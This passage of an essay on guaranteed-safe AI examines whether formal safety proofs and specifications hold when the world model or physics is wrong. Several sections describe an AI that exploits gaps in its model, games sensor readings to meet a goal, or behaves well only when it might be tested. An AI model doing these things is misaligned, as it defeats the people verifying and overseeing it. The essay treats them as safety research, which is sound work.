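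The defender is right about bridges, but the critic is probably right about an AI that acts freely in the world. The critic's argument is even stronger for undiscovered physics, because allowing for a range of decelerations covers worn tyres but not an unknown effect on the steering.

### Cryptography that does not rely on quantum mechanics

Cryptographers have gone furthest in proving security without relying on a particular theory of physics. Quantum key distribution lets two people create a secret key by exchanging particles such as photons. An eavesdropper has to measure the particles to learn the key. According to quantum mechanics, this disturbs the particles in a way that the two people can detect by comparing some of their results. Physicists have used this to prove that the key is secret if quantum mechanics is correct.

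The security proofs for quantum key distribution also assume that the equipment behaves as described. Attackers found that they could influence the light detectors in some real equipment with signals that the proofs did not cover, and so learn the key without causing the expected disturbance. The attacks worked because the designers had left out known physics, not because quantum mechanics was wrong.

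Barrett, Hardy and Kent (2005), in *No Signalling and Quantum Key Distribution*, asked whether a cryptographic key could stay secret even if quantum mechanics were wrong. They allow an eavesdropper to use any physics and to supply the particles. Their main condition is that nothing the eavesdropper does can allow faster-than-light signalling.

The idea depends on a test that John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt proposed in 1969, now known as CHSH. Alice and Bob each receive one particle of a pair and choose one of two measurements, 0 or 1. Each result is +1 or −1. Let E(x, y) be the average product of their results when Alice chooses x and Bob chooses y. They calculate

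S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Suppose the particles carry instructions that fix every result in advance. Call Alice's two possible results a₀ and a₁, and Bob's b₀ and b₁. Then S is the average of

a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

Since b₀ and b₁ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore 2 or −2, and S cannot be more than 2.

| What Alice and Bob assume | Largest possible S |
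|---|---|
| Instructions in the particles fix every result in advance | 2 |
| Quantum mechanics | 2√2, or about 2.83 |
| Only that their measurements cannot send signals | 4 |

To reach 4, the results would always have to agree for three combinations of measurements and always disagree for the fourth. Each person's results could look like tosses of a fair coin, so neither could tell which measurement the other had chosen, and no signal would pass between them. No known physical system does this, but the speed limit alone does not forbid it.

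If S is greater than 2, Eve cannot have a complete list of the results. If she did, some of Bob's results would have to depend on what Alice chose to measure, and anyone with the list could use this to send a signal faster than light. The argument does not rely on any description of photons, detectors or quantum states. *Device-independent quantum key distribution* (2010) notes the advantage of basing such a proof on the results Alice and Bob observe. If their detectors malfunction in a way that lets Eve fix the results, the test will reveal it.

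Barrett and colleagues use a longer version of the test, in which Alice and Bob each choose among N measurement angles. Quantum mechanics predicts that their results will nearly always be opposite when the angles are the same or adjacent. Alice and Bob publish the results for every pair of particles except one, and start again if any published pair breaks this rule. Otherwise, the last pair gives them one secret bit. With 10,000 angles, results fixed in advance would break the rule at least once in 15,000 comparisons on average, while quantum mechanics predicts a failure about once in 60 million.

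Such a weak assumption makes the method very inefficient. With 10,000 angles and the settings the paper suggests, Alice and Bob would use 100 billion pairs to produce one bit, and they would need a channel with no noise. *Device-independent quantum key distribution secure against collective attacks* (2009) describes later methods that tolerate noise and produce keys at a useful rate, but their proofs covered only an Eve who attacks each pair separately. The 2009 paper goes back to assuming quantum mechanics, because nobody has a good experimental reason to doubt it.

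### The walls of the laboratory

Besides the speed limit, Alice and Bob have to make one assumption about physics, which is that no information about their measurements leaks out of their laboratories. Barrett and colleagues describe a kind of theory in which information about every measurement spreads outwards at the speed of light, and Eve can pick it up later. Such a theory is logically consistent and breaks no speed limit, but it would make secret keys impossible.

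The cryptographic proof assumes, as all cryptography must, that the two laboratories are secure, which excludes theories that let information leak out of them. Neither quantum mechanics nor relativity implies that a laboratory is secure, so an unknown force that carried information about the detectors through the walls would defeat the proof without contradicting either theory. The proof therefore covers a great deal of new physics, but only between the two laboratories.

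A proof about an AI system could rest on broad principles in the same way. If nothing travels faster than light, no machine on Earth can affect the Moon in less than about 1.3 seconds, whatever it discovers. But few of the harms people worry about can be ruled out this way.

Conservation of energy looks more useful, since a device can't release more energy than it contains or receives. But Kelvin's limits on the Sun's age rested on the same principle, and they failed because he didn't know all the places where energy can be stored. Relativity now gives a limit, mc², that covers every kind of store. For a kilogram of matter, it is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about a thousand times what uranium fission releases, so a proof based on this limit would have remained valid after the discovery of nuclear energy. But that much energy also equals more than 20 million tonnes of TNT, which no building could withstand,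 so the proof would have to forbid even a kilogram of matter.

### Experiments that nature has already done

Sometimes people can judge whether something is safe without relying on theory, by checking whether the same thing has already happened in nature without harm. Physicists used this argument when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a tiny black hole or a new form of matter that would consume the Earth. Nobody could calculate the consequences of every undiscovered law, but the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions at least as energetic as the collider's.

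The argument gives a rough upper limit on the risk. If n similar trials have occurred in nature without a disaster, and each had a chance p of causing one, the probability of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n that is about 5%, so a much higher risk is hard to believe. A hundred thousand trials would limit the risk to about 3 in 100,000 per trial, whatever the laws of physics are. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative, but this does not apply to the Moon or to distant stars.

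The trials have to be similar in the ways that matter, and judging this takes some physics. When a cosmic ray hits the atmosphere, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth. A head-on collision between two beams could leave something nearly at rest, which the Earth's gravity would capture. Physicists answered this objection by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived even though they are dense enough to stop fast-moving products. Their answer depends on estimates of how strongly these products would interact with matter, so it relies on some of the theory that the argument was meant to avoid.

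Many things people build have no natural precedent. Some quantum computers run at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, far colder than any known place in nature. As far as anyone knows, computer chips don't occur in nature either. A superintelligence that designed new machines would keep producing arrangements of matter with no record of past behavior.

Even a close precedent can mislead when someone deliberately rearranges the same materials. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained a nuclear chain reaction for hundreds of thousands of years. Groundwater kept the reaction going, and the reaction slowed whenever its heat boiled the water away. A geologist who knew only about Oklo could have concluded that chain reactions in uranium are gentle and regulate themselves, which is true of wet ore in the ground but not of the same metal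 in a bomb.

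## Does the safety specification keep its meaning when physics changes?

Averaging over theories, or proving a system safe under all of them, helps when the world model may be wrong. But developers write the safety specification in the model's terms, so new physics can also change what those terms refer to.

Suppose that engineers in 1890 specify that a switch in one city must open before a switch in another city, 3,000 kilometres away, closes. They would have seen no need to define "before". According to special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, people who move relative to each other can disagree about the order. Let Δt be the time between the two events by clocks on the ground, and Δx the distance between the cities. Someone who travels from the first city towards the second at speed v measures the time between the events as

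Δt′ = (Δt − vΔx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. If vΔx/c² is larger than Δt, the result is negative, which means that the second switch closes before the first one opens. For a satellite moving at 7.5 kilometres per second, this happens whenever Δt is less than a quarter of a microsecond. Faster observers would reverse longer gaps, up to 10 milliseconds, which is the time light takes to travel between the cities. For any shorter gap, "the first switch opened before the second closed" is neither true nor false until someone says whose clocks count.

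The engineers could repair the specification by defining the order by clocks on the ground, or by requiring that a signal from the first switch have time to reach the second before the second closes. A gap of one millisecond satisfies the clock rule but not the signal rule. The right rule depends on why the engineers wanted the order, so relativity doesn't settle the choice. If the second switch has to stay open whenever the first one jams, they need the signal rule.

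### Accurate predictions and a dead bystander

This can happen even if every prediction is correct. The engineers' model could correctly predict the reading of every clock on the ground, and their specification would still be ambiguous.

A specification can remain true but stop describing what its author meant by safe, which can be worse than ambiguity. In 1890, before radioactivity was discovered, a chemist might have specified that a sealed metal capsule is safe if nothing leaks out, the pressure inside stays constant and the surface stays below 40 °C. A capsule containing a fortieth of a gram of radioactive cobalt could meet all three conditions. The cobalt gives off less than half a watt of heat, so a cautious model that allowed for a little stray heat would correctly predict that the conditions hold. But a person who spent a day one metre away could still die, because gamma rays pass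 through the metal.

A runtime monitor would not catch this, because none of the model's predictions failed. Proving the specification under many theories would not help either if they all described the capsule only by its leaks, pressure and temperature.

### De Blanc's corridor

An AI system whose goal refers to things in its world model has the same problem when it improves the model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. He describes an agent that uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states meet its goal.

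One possible solution is to define the goal by sensor readings, which exist under any theory. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings, which are only a proxy for it. An agent that had to keep a thermometer at 20 °C could put the thermometer in a box held at that temperature.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U a function that gives each state of O₀ a value. He looks for a map φ that assigns each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The value of a new state is then the average of U over its distribution, written U ∘ φ.

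To choose φ, de Blanc compares how the two models behave. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the chances of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A lists the chances of each sensor reading in each state. A companion map φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, translates old states into new ones. The maps should satisfy

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

so that translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating back gives nearly the same result as acting in the new model, and so that both models predict similar readings. The same should hold with the models swapped. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

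In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

| New location | Old location it stands for |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
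| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The sensor readings match each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one. New location 2 corresponds to old location 2 because both are one step from the left end, and new location 4 corresponds to old location 3 because both are one step from the right end. The middle location has no good counterpart. If it stood for old location 2, a step right would lead to the correct place, but a step left should reach the end of the corridor and doesn't. The error is reversed for old location 3, so the search divides the probability between the two. The translated goal is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

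The example works well partly because the goal is at an end, which the agent can sense. Suppose instead that a safety specification forbade old location 2 because the floor there was weak, and that no sensor could detect the weakness. The map would forbid new location 2 and half-forbid the middle. But the floor in the middle either holds or gives way, and the structure of the two models doesn't show which.

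De Blanc presents the method as a starting point and says it is ad hoc and too slow for large models. He suggests that programmers could list a family of possible models and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. But they could not include a model based on a law nobody had thought of.

### An agent that makes diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how to keep an agent aiming at the same things while its model of the world changes. The example is an agent that should make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers measure diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, which seems a much clearer goal than "avoid harm".

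Now suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give the agent unlimited computing power and let it consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, a person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. The agent can't consider that idea, so the simplest explanation available to it is a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would predict its observations correctly, but it would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world outside the computer, and it is unclear what it would do in the real world.

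Real developers would not restrict a system so severely, but a more flexible agent would still face choices that its programmers had not made. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons. The programmers' definition doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe minds by their parts and abilities, any precise definition of "person" includes or excludes chimpanzees, and either choice is a moral one.

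One commenter on the article thinks the difficulty comes from the toy example. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" or "programmer" means could relearn it the same way under a new theory, and that writing the definition into a fixed model is an obvious dead end. This is a good reply for agents that learn their goals, but it helps less with guaranteed safe AI, where people write the specification in a model's terms so that a verifier can reason about it.

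Unlike the diamond agent, developers of verified systems can stop and rewrite the specification themselves. If a new world model had no term for "atom", a proof assistant would reject any specification that used the word. But if the new model kept a word and changed its meaning, the old specification might pass without a warning. And if only the AI system knew the new physics, nobody else would realise the specification needed rewriting.

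### What survives from an old theory

Physicists rarely have to abandon an old concept altogether, because a new theory has to reproduce its predecessor's successes. At the braking vehicle's 20 metres per second, relativity corrects Newton's mechanics by about two parts in a million billion, so "speed", "distance" and "before" keep their meanings. For the same reason, "temperature" remained a usable concept after quantum mechanics, and "person" should remain one after future changes in physics.

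The essay *An Ontology of Representations* lists reasons to doubt that the match is exact. Galileo's rule that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate strictly contradicts Newton's theory, in which gravity weakens with height. This hardly matters for safety, because a small margin covers the difference. It is more serious when a term such as "mass" changes meaning. In Newton's physics, total mass never changes, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, the mass of an object at rest has neither property in general.

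Suppose a specification requires the mass of a sealed vessel's contents to stay constant to within a milligram per kilogram, as a check that nothing has escaped. Burning a kilogram of hydrogen and oxygen and letting the heat out reduces the mass by less than 0.2 micrograms, which is well within the limit. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 reduces it by about 0.9 grams, which exceeds the limit even if no atom leaves the vessel. Constant mass is therefore a reliable test for leaks during chemical reactions, but not in a reactor.

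Where known physics is accurate, a new theory should recover the old concepts, so a safety specification written in those concepts should keep its meaning for a system that stays in that domain. Outside it, the old theory has no successes for the new one to reproduce, so the old concepts may not apply.

### Specifications about people

Developers could also write specifications about people and everyday objects instead of particles. If the chemist had written "nobody near the capsule dies", the discovery of radioactivity would not have changed what the sentence meant.

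This is good advice, but it moves the difficulty into the world model. To prove that nobody dies, the verifier needs a model of everything that can kill a person, and a model from 1890 would leave out radiation. If radiation killed the bystander, the model's prediction would be wrong, while the specification would keep its meaning. That is an improvement, because investigators would at least see that the specification had been violated, though the original objection from unknown physics still applies.

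The verifier would also need to connect descriptions at different levels. People think about an aeroplane's flight in terms of wings and its fuel in terms of atoms, and they switch easily between the two. According to Arbital, nobody had proposed a formal account of how to reason across such levels, even one that assumes unlimited computing power.

Words about people can also lose their clear meaning, even without new physics. Before mechanical ventilators spread in the 1950s, a person whose brain had stopped working soon lost their heartbeat as well, so "dead" needed no finer definition. Ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped, so doctors and legislators had to decide whether such a patient was dead. A superintelligence that could copy, pause or partly rebuild a brain would raise many more such questions, which a specification that forbids killing would not answer.

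### Do all learners find the same concepts?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as summarised in LessWrong's *Natural abstraction*, is that many kinds of mind will learn to reason about the world with roughly the high-level concepts that people use. If this is true, developers could hope that an AI's new theory would still contain our concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to carry over. Alice and Bob have different theories that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium. Alice's concept is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

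- Mediation: once you know the concept's value, learning about one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: you can work out the concept's value from either part alone.

Temperature approximately meets both. Each part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and apart from that shared temperature, the molecules in different parts move independently. Under the theorem, Bob can calculate Alice's concept from his own concepts, whatever they are, as long as his also account for everything the two parts have in common. The parts have the temperature in common, so Bob's concepts must contain it. The result tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee.

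Both conditions can fail in unfamiliar situations. In a lit fluorescent tube, the electrons are at roughly 10,000 °C while the gas atoms stay near 40 °C. Redundancy fails because the electrons and the atoms give different temperatures, and the atoms satisfy "keep the tube below 100 °C" while the electrons don't. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An AI that has discovered new physics would agree with us about ordinary gases but not about cases where its theory differs from ours, and the theorem guarantees nothing in those cases.

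In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) tested whether neural networks converge on the same theory when trained to predict the motion of simple mechanical systems. Each network could build its law of motion from 172 mathematical terms. A network trained only on a weight on a spring predicted the motion well with a law of 42 significant terms, although a single term is enough. As the researchers added systems, the networks tended to settle on a law resembling one of the textbook formulations of mechanics, but they sometimes split into groups with different theories.

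Evidence from larger models is in dispute. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that AI models of all kinds are converging on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike merely because of their size. It corrected for this by comparing each similarity score with scores for randomly mismatched inputs. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared, but the same items still tended to be close neighbours across models.

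*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 on a similarity measure and trained ones 0.612, and attributes the remaining agreement to shared designs and data. However, in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, and they consider the question of overall convergence open.

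Agreement about which things are similar would not be enough for a specification. Two systems might agree that a burn is more like a scald than like a bruise and still disagree about how hot something must be before it counts as harmful. A reader of *The Plan 2025 Update*, a progress report on Wentworth's research, also doubts that concepts such as love and consciousness come naturally to an AI, because they may depend on having a human kind of mind. The concept of harm could well depend on that too.

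*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the question about new physics. It compares 59 AI models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the most accurate models represented matter in similar ways. On very different structures, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information. By some measures these representations looked even more alike, but only because they all missed the same details.

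These models are far from superintelligent, and the unfamiliar structures obeyed known laws. *An Ontology of Representations* adds that even vast datasets come from instruments people designed around their own theories, so models may agree because their data reflects our view of the world. A superintelligence that ran its own experiments in a new domain might develop concepts that fit that domain well, but the people writing the specification would still be using concepts they had learned elsewhere.

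## How much assurance is left if the model may be wrong?

Nobody can prove that a world model is true, but developers can ask how much confidence a proof gives when the model might be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple answer in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers n steps of the system's operation, and at each step the model has a chance of at most ε of going wrong for the first time. If the system provably meets the specification in the model, it will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

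(1 − ε)ⁿ

The true probability may be higher, because a model can be wrong about something harmless.

For a million steps, the formula gives 0.999 if ε is one in a billion, but only 0.37 if ε is one in a million. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. In a year it takes about 315 million steps, for which the formula gives only 0.73 even if ε is one in a billion.

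Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest running a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes the proof easier but doesn't reduce the risk by itself, since ten periods of 100,000 steps are together as risky as one period of a million. The time limit helps if the developers use each pause to test the model against new measurements and so reduce ε.

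The formula suits errors that occur at random, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. If the model omits an undiscovered law, however, the omission is there from the first step. A system might run for a billion steps without the law making any difference, and then build a new device whose behavior depends on it. An error rate measured during ordinary operation would be no guide to ε at that point.

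### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, treat the soundness of a whole argument as a single uncertain fact, which suits undiscovered laws better. They were interested in claims that particle colliders are safe. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

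The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by the probability of that case. A safety report provides only P(X | A). If it correctly deduces from its assumptions that a disaster is impossible, then P(X | A) = 0, but there could still be a real risk because the argument may be flawed. A formal safety proof has the same limitation, because A includes the claim that the world model is accurate.

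In an invented example, the risk is 10⁻⁹ if the model is right, the chance that the model is wrong is 10⁻⁴, and the risk in that case is 10⁻². The total risk is just over 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the figure in the proof, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A better proof that eliminated the risk when the model is right would lower the total by only 0.1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would nearly halve it. Ord and colleagues, who reason this way, point out that even someone who gave their method only a 10% chance of being right should raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

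Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Cokol and colleagues found in 2007 that journals in MEDLINE, a biomedical database, retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Using a statistical model, they estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a lower limit on serious errors because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted, though they accept that physics may have fewer errors than medicine. By this standard, the invented 10⁻⁴ is optimistic.

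They then divide the argument into its theory T, its model M and its calculations C:

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

Here T and M mean that the theory and the model, respectively, are accurate enough for the purpose, and C means that the calculations are correct. People often miscalculate even when lives depend on the result. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

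An argument about an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York, put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 10⁻⁴ chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a real flaw. The argument had ignored the fact that only survivors can look back at a safe record.

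Formal verification removes most of the risk of error in the calculations, and a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of known physics would remove most of the risk of error in the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a serious flaw is 1% in the calculations, 1% in the model and 0.01% in the theory. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 2%. Verifying the calculations reduces it to about 1%. Adding a soundness proof would reduce it to about 0.01%, the chance that undiscovered physics matters, but nobody has such a proof for a general AI system.

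People easily blame undiscovered physics for mistakes that have other causes. Ord and colleagues cite Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a failure of theory, because he didn't know about radioactivity, but his main mistake was assuming that the Earth is rigid, which is a failure of the model.

### How an adversary changes the sum

The first example assumed that a wrong model leads to disaster in only 1 of 100 cases. This might be reasonable for a bridge, because most gaps in a model are harmless and a bridge does not search for the harmful ones.

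Even if the model is wrong about very few actions, a superintelligence might find one of them. Suppose the model is wrong about one in every million actions available to a system. A system that chose 100 actions at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one that the model is wrong about. A blind search would need about a million attempts to find such an action, while a superintelligence that could work out where the model was wrong would need only one attempt.

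If a wrong model almost always leads to disaster, P(X | ¬A) is close to 1 and the total risk rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. It cannot rise much further while P(¬A) stays the same, because

P(X) ≤ P(X | A) + P(¬A)

The chance that the model is wrong therefore limits the risk even from a perfect adversary.

However, an adversary can also increase P(¬A) by creating conditions that the model would not otherwise have to cover. A model might be very likely to include everything that matters in the ordinary running of a power grid, but much less likely to do so for any machine a superintelligence might build. The figures in the table are invented.

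| System | Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Adversary kept within tested conditions | 10⁻⁴ | About 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Adversary free to build new machines | 10⁻² | About 1 | 10⁻² |

The last two rows show why limits on energy, materials and equipment are worth having even if no proof can cover everything.

Setting the risk to 1 if the model is wrong may be too pessimistic when the model is missing a new fundamental law. An ordinary program was enough to exploit the known physics that the model of the memory chips left out, but if Carroll is right, exploiting a new law would probably take large, conspicuous equipment.

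### Can anyone justify a figure for unknown laws?

The calculations so far used made-up values for P(¬A). Physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider faced a similar question. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they never published a probability that the collider would create a dangerous black hole. But in a talk at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure could be a fair estimate of the risk if the analysis is right, but it isn't a credible estimate of the total risk, because no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

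Ord and colleagues think nobody has much idea of the risk if the collider analysis is wrong, so they work backwards from what society might accept. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that might kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the analysis had a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low. With a superintelligent adversary, the risk given a flaw is close to 1, so the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Such a claim seems hard to defend for conditions that nobody has tested.

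History gives only a crude estimate of the yearly chance of a usable discovery in fundamental physics. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not happened in n trials has a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. If the pion was the last such discovery, as Carroll suggests, 79 years have passed without another, which gives about 1.2% a year. Carroll's physical arguments suggest a much lower figure, but an AI that did decades of research in a year could raise it. Reasonable estimates could differ by several orders of magnitude.

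*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers have to use such rough figures anyway. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers often have to estimate probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, because that is also a choice with risks.

The opposite danger, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, a sufficiently terrible story could be used to forbid any action. For instance, nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The same reasoning applies to undiscovered physics in an ordinary machine, since an unknown effect is about as likely to prevent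 an accident as to cause one, but it fails when an adversary looks for harmful effects and ignores helpful ones.

### What testing can show

Tests can provide evidence of safety even when the theory is in doubt, because they don't require a theory of how the machine works. If a system passes n independent tests that resemble its later use, its failure rate is probably below 3/n, as in the cosmic-ray argument. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an automated vehicle that drives a million miles safely, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. "Probably" is fair, but the evidence is weak, because a vehicle that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of the same record, by the formula at the start of this section. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, its makers would need three million miles without a failure.

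Testing alone would take far too long to show that the most critical systems are safe enough. The most serious failures in aircraft are supposed to happen less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, therefore says that assessors also need other evidence, strong enough to justify high confidence before the tests begin.

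A proof can provide some confidence that a system never fails. Suppose a proof and a review of its assumptions make developers 90% sure of this, and that otherwise the system fails once in 1,000 runs. After 5,000 runs without a failure, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 99.9%. From the tests alone, they could conclude only that the system probably fails less than about once in 1,700 runs.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a more cautious version of this method. Assessors state how sure they are that the failure rate is below some figure, then calculate using the least favourable prior that fits their statement. Strong initial confidence can still reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But all the tests must use the same version of the software, which is a problem for an AI system that keeps learning.

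The method also fails if a flawed system behaves well whenever it might be under test. Such a system would pass all 5,000 runs, so the passes would be no evidence against the flaw and the developers' confidence would stay at 90%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses less extreme versions of this problem. One success may make the next more likely for reasons unrelated to reliability, or the check for failures may be faulty. A cautious assessor may then learn little from a long record without failures, unless there are other reasons to think the system could be fault-free.

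### What each side would accept as evidence

People who assess ordinary software have had a similar dispute. Bertolino and Strigini describe two extreme positions. The "statistical" one requires inference from realistic testing or operation, and the "perfectionist" one requires convincing signs that the software has no defects.

Tegmark and Omohundro are close to the perfectionists. They would accept a machine-checked proof from axioms that describe the device, and no number of successful tests would replace it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from history for theory over trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper understanding of engineering later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

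That is a good argument for theory, but engineers achieved the improvement with calculations and safety margins, not proofs about real bridges, and they did not face an adversary. The main problem with relying on proof alone is that even a perfect proof does not affect the risk if the model is wrong.

A second position is that proof should be one part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for a safety case with quantitative guarantees, based on theoretical evidence, empirical evidence or both. They want developers to combine several layers of protection, and they want regulators and the public to be able to challenge the assumptions. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write of "the inevitability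 of uncertainty" in such arguments and expect them to keep relying on expert judgement.

Supporters of this position would accept proofs about the software, measurements that limit how strong unknown forces could be in the operating conditions, test records and criticism from independent experts. They would also value a second, independent argument. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 0.01%. The collider's defenders argued that any black holes would evaporate, and also cited the survival of dense stars as evidence of safety if they did not. But two proofs based on the same physics are not independent of an error in that physics. A physical barrier between an AI system and laboratory equipment would be more useful than a second proof, as long as the barrier did not fail for the same reason as the first argument.

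This position fits the arithmetic best because it requires evidence about both terms of the sum. It also makes very strong claims hard to support. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and assume that it always fails if they are wrong. They can then say only that the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1%. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* notes that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it is as reliable as required.

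Other critics think proof gives false comfort. They complain that advocates use simple, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that they are needed. They also point to Mars missions, about half of which have failed. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave the rest. One critic adds that anyone who believed the guarantee would see no point in monitoring the system for surprises. This argument is weak, because a conditional guarantee needs a monitor to check its conditions. But the critics' request for a working demonstration is reasonable. A convincing one would involve stating a limit on a real machine's failure rate in advance, then comparing it with the rate observed over years of operation.

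The arithmetic also supports the worry about false comfort. Suppose developers have no proof for an AI system and think their model of it has a 1% chance of being wrong. They give the system so little access to equipment that a wrong model would lead to disaster in only 1 in 1,000 cases, so the risk from a wrong model is 10⁻⁵. Further work then reduces the chance that the model is wrong to 10⁻⁴ and yields a proof. Reassured, they give the system its own laboratory, where a wrong model would almost certainly lead to disaster, so the risk rises to about 10⁻⁴. These figures are also invented, but they show that people could be in ten times as much danger even with a proof and a model 100 times more reliable, if the proof persuaded developers to remove the other protections.
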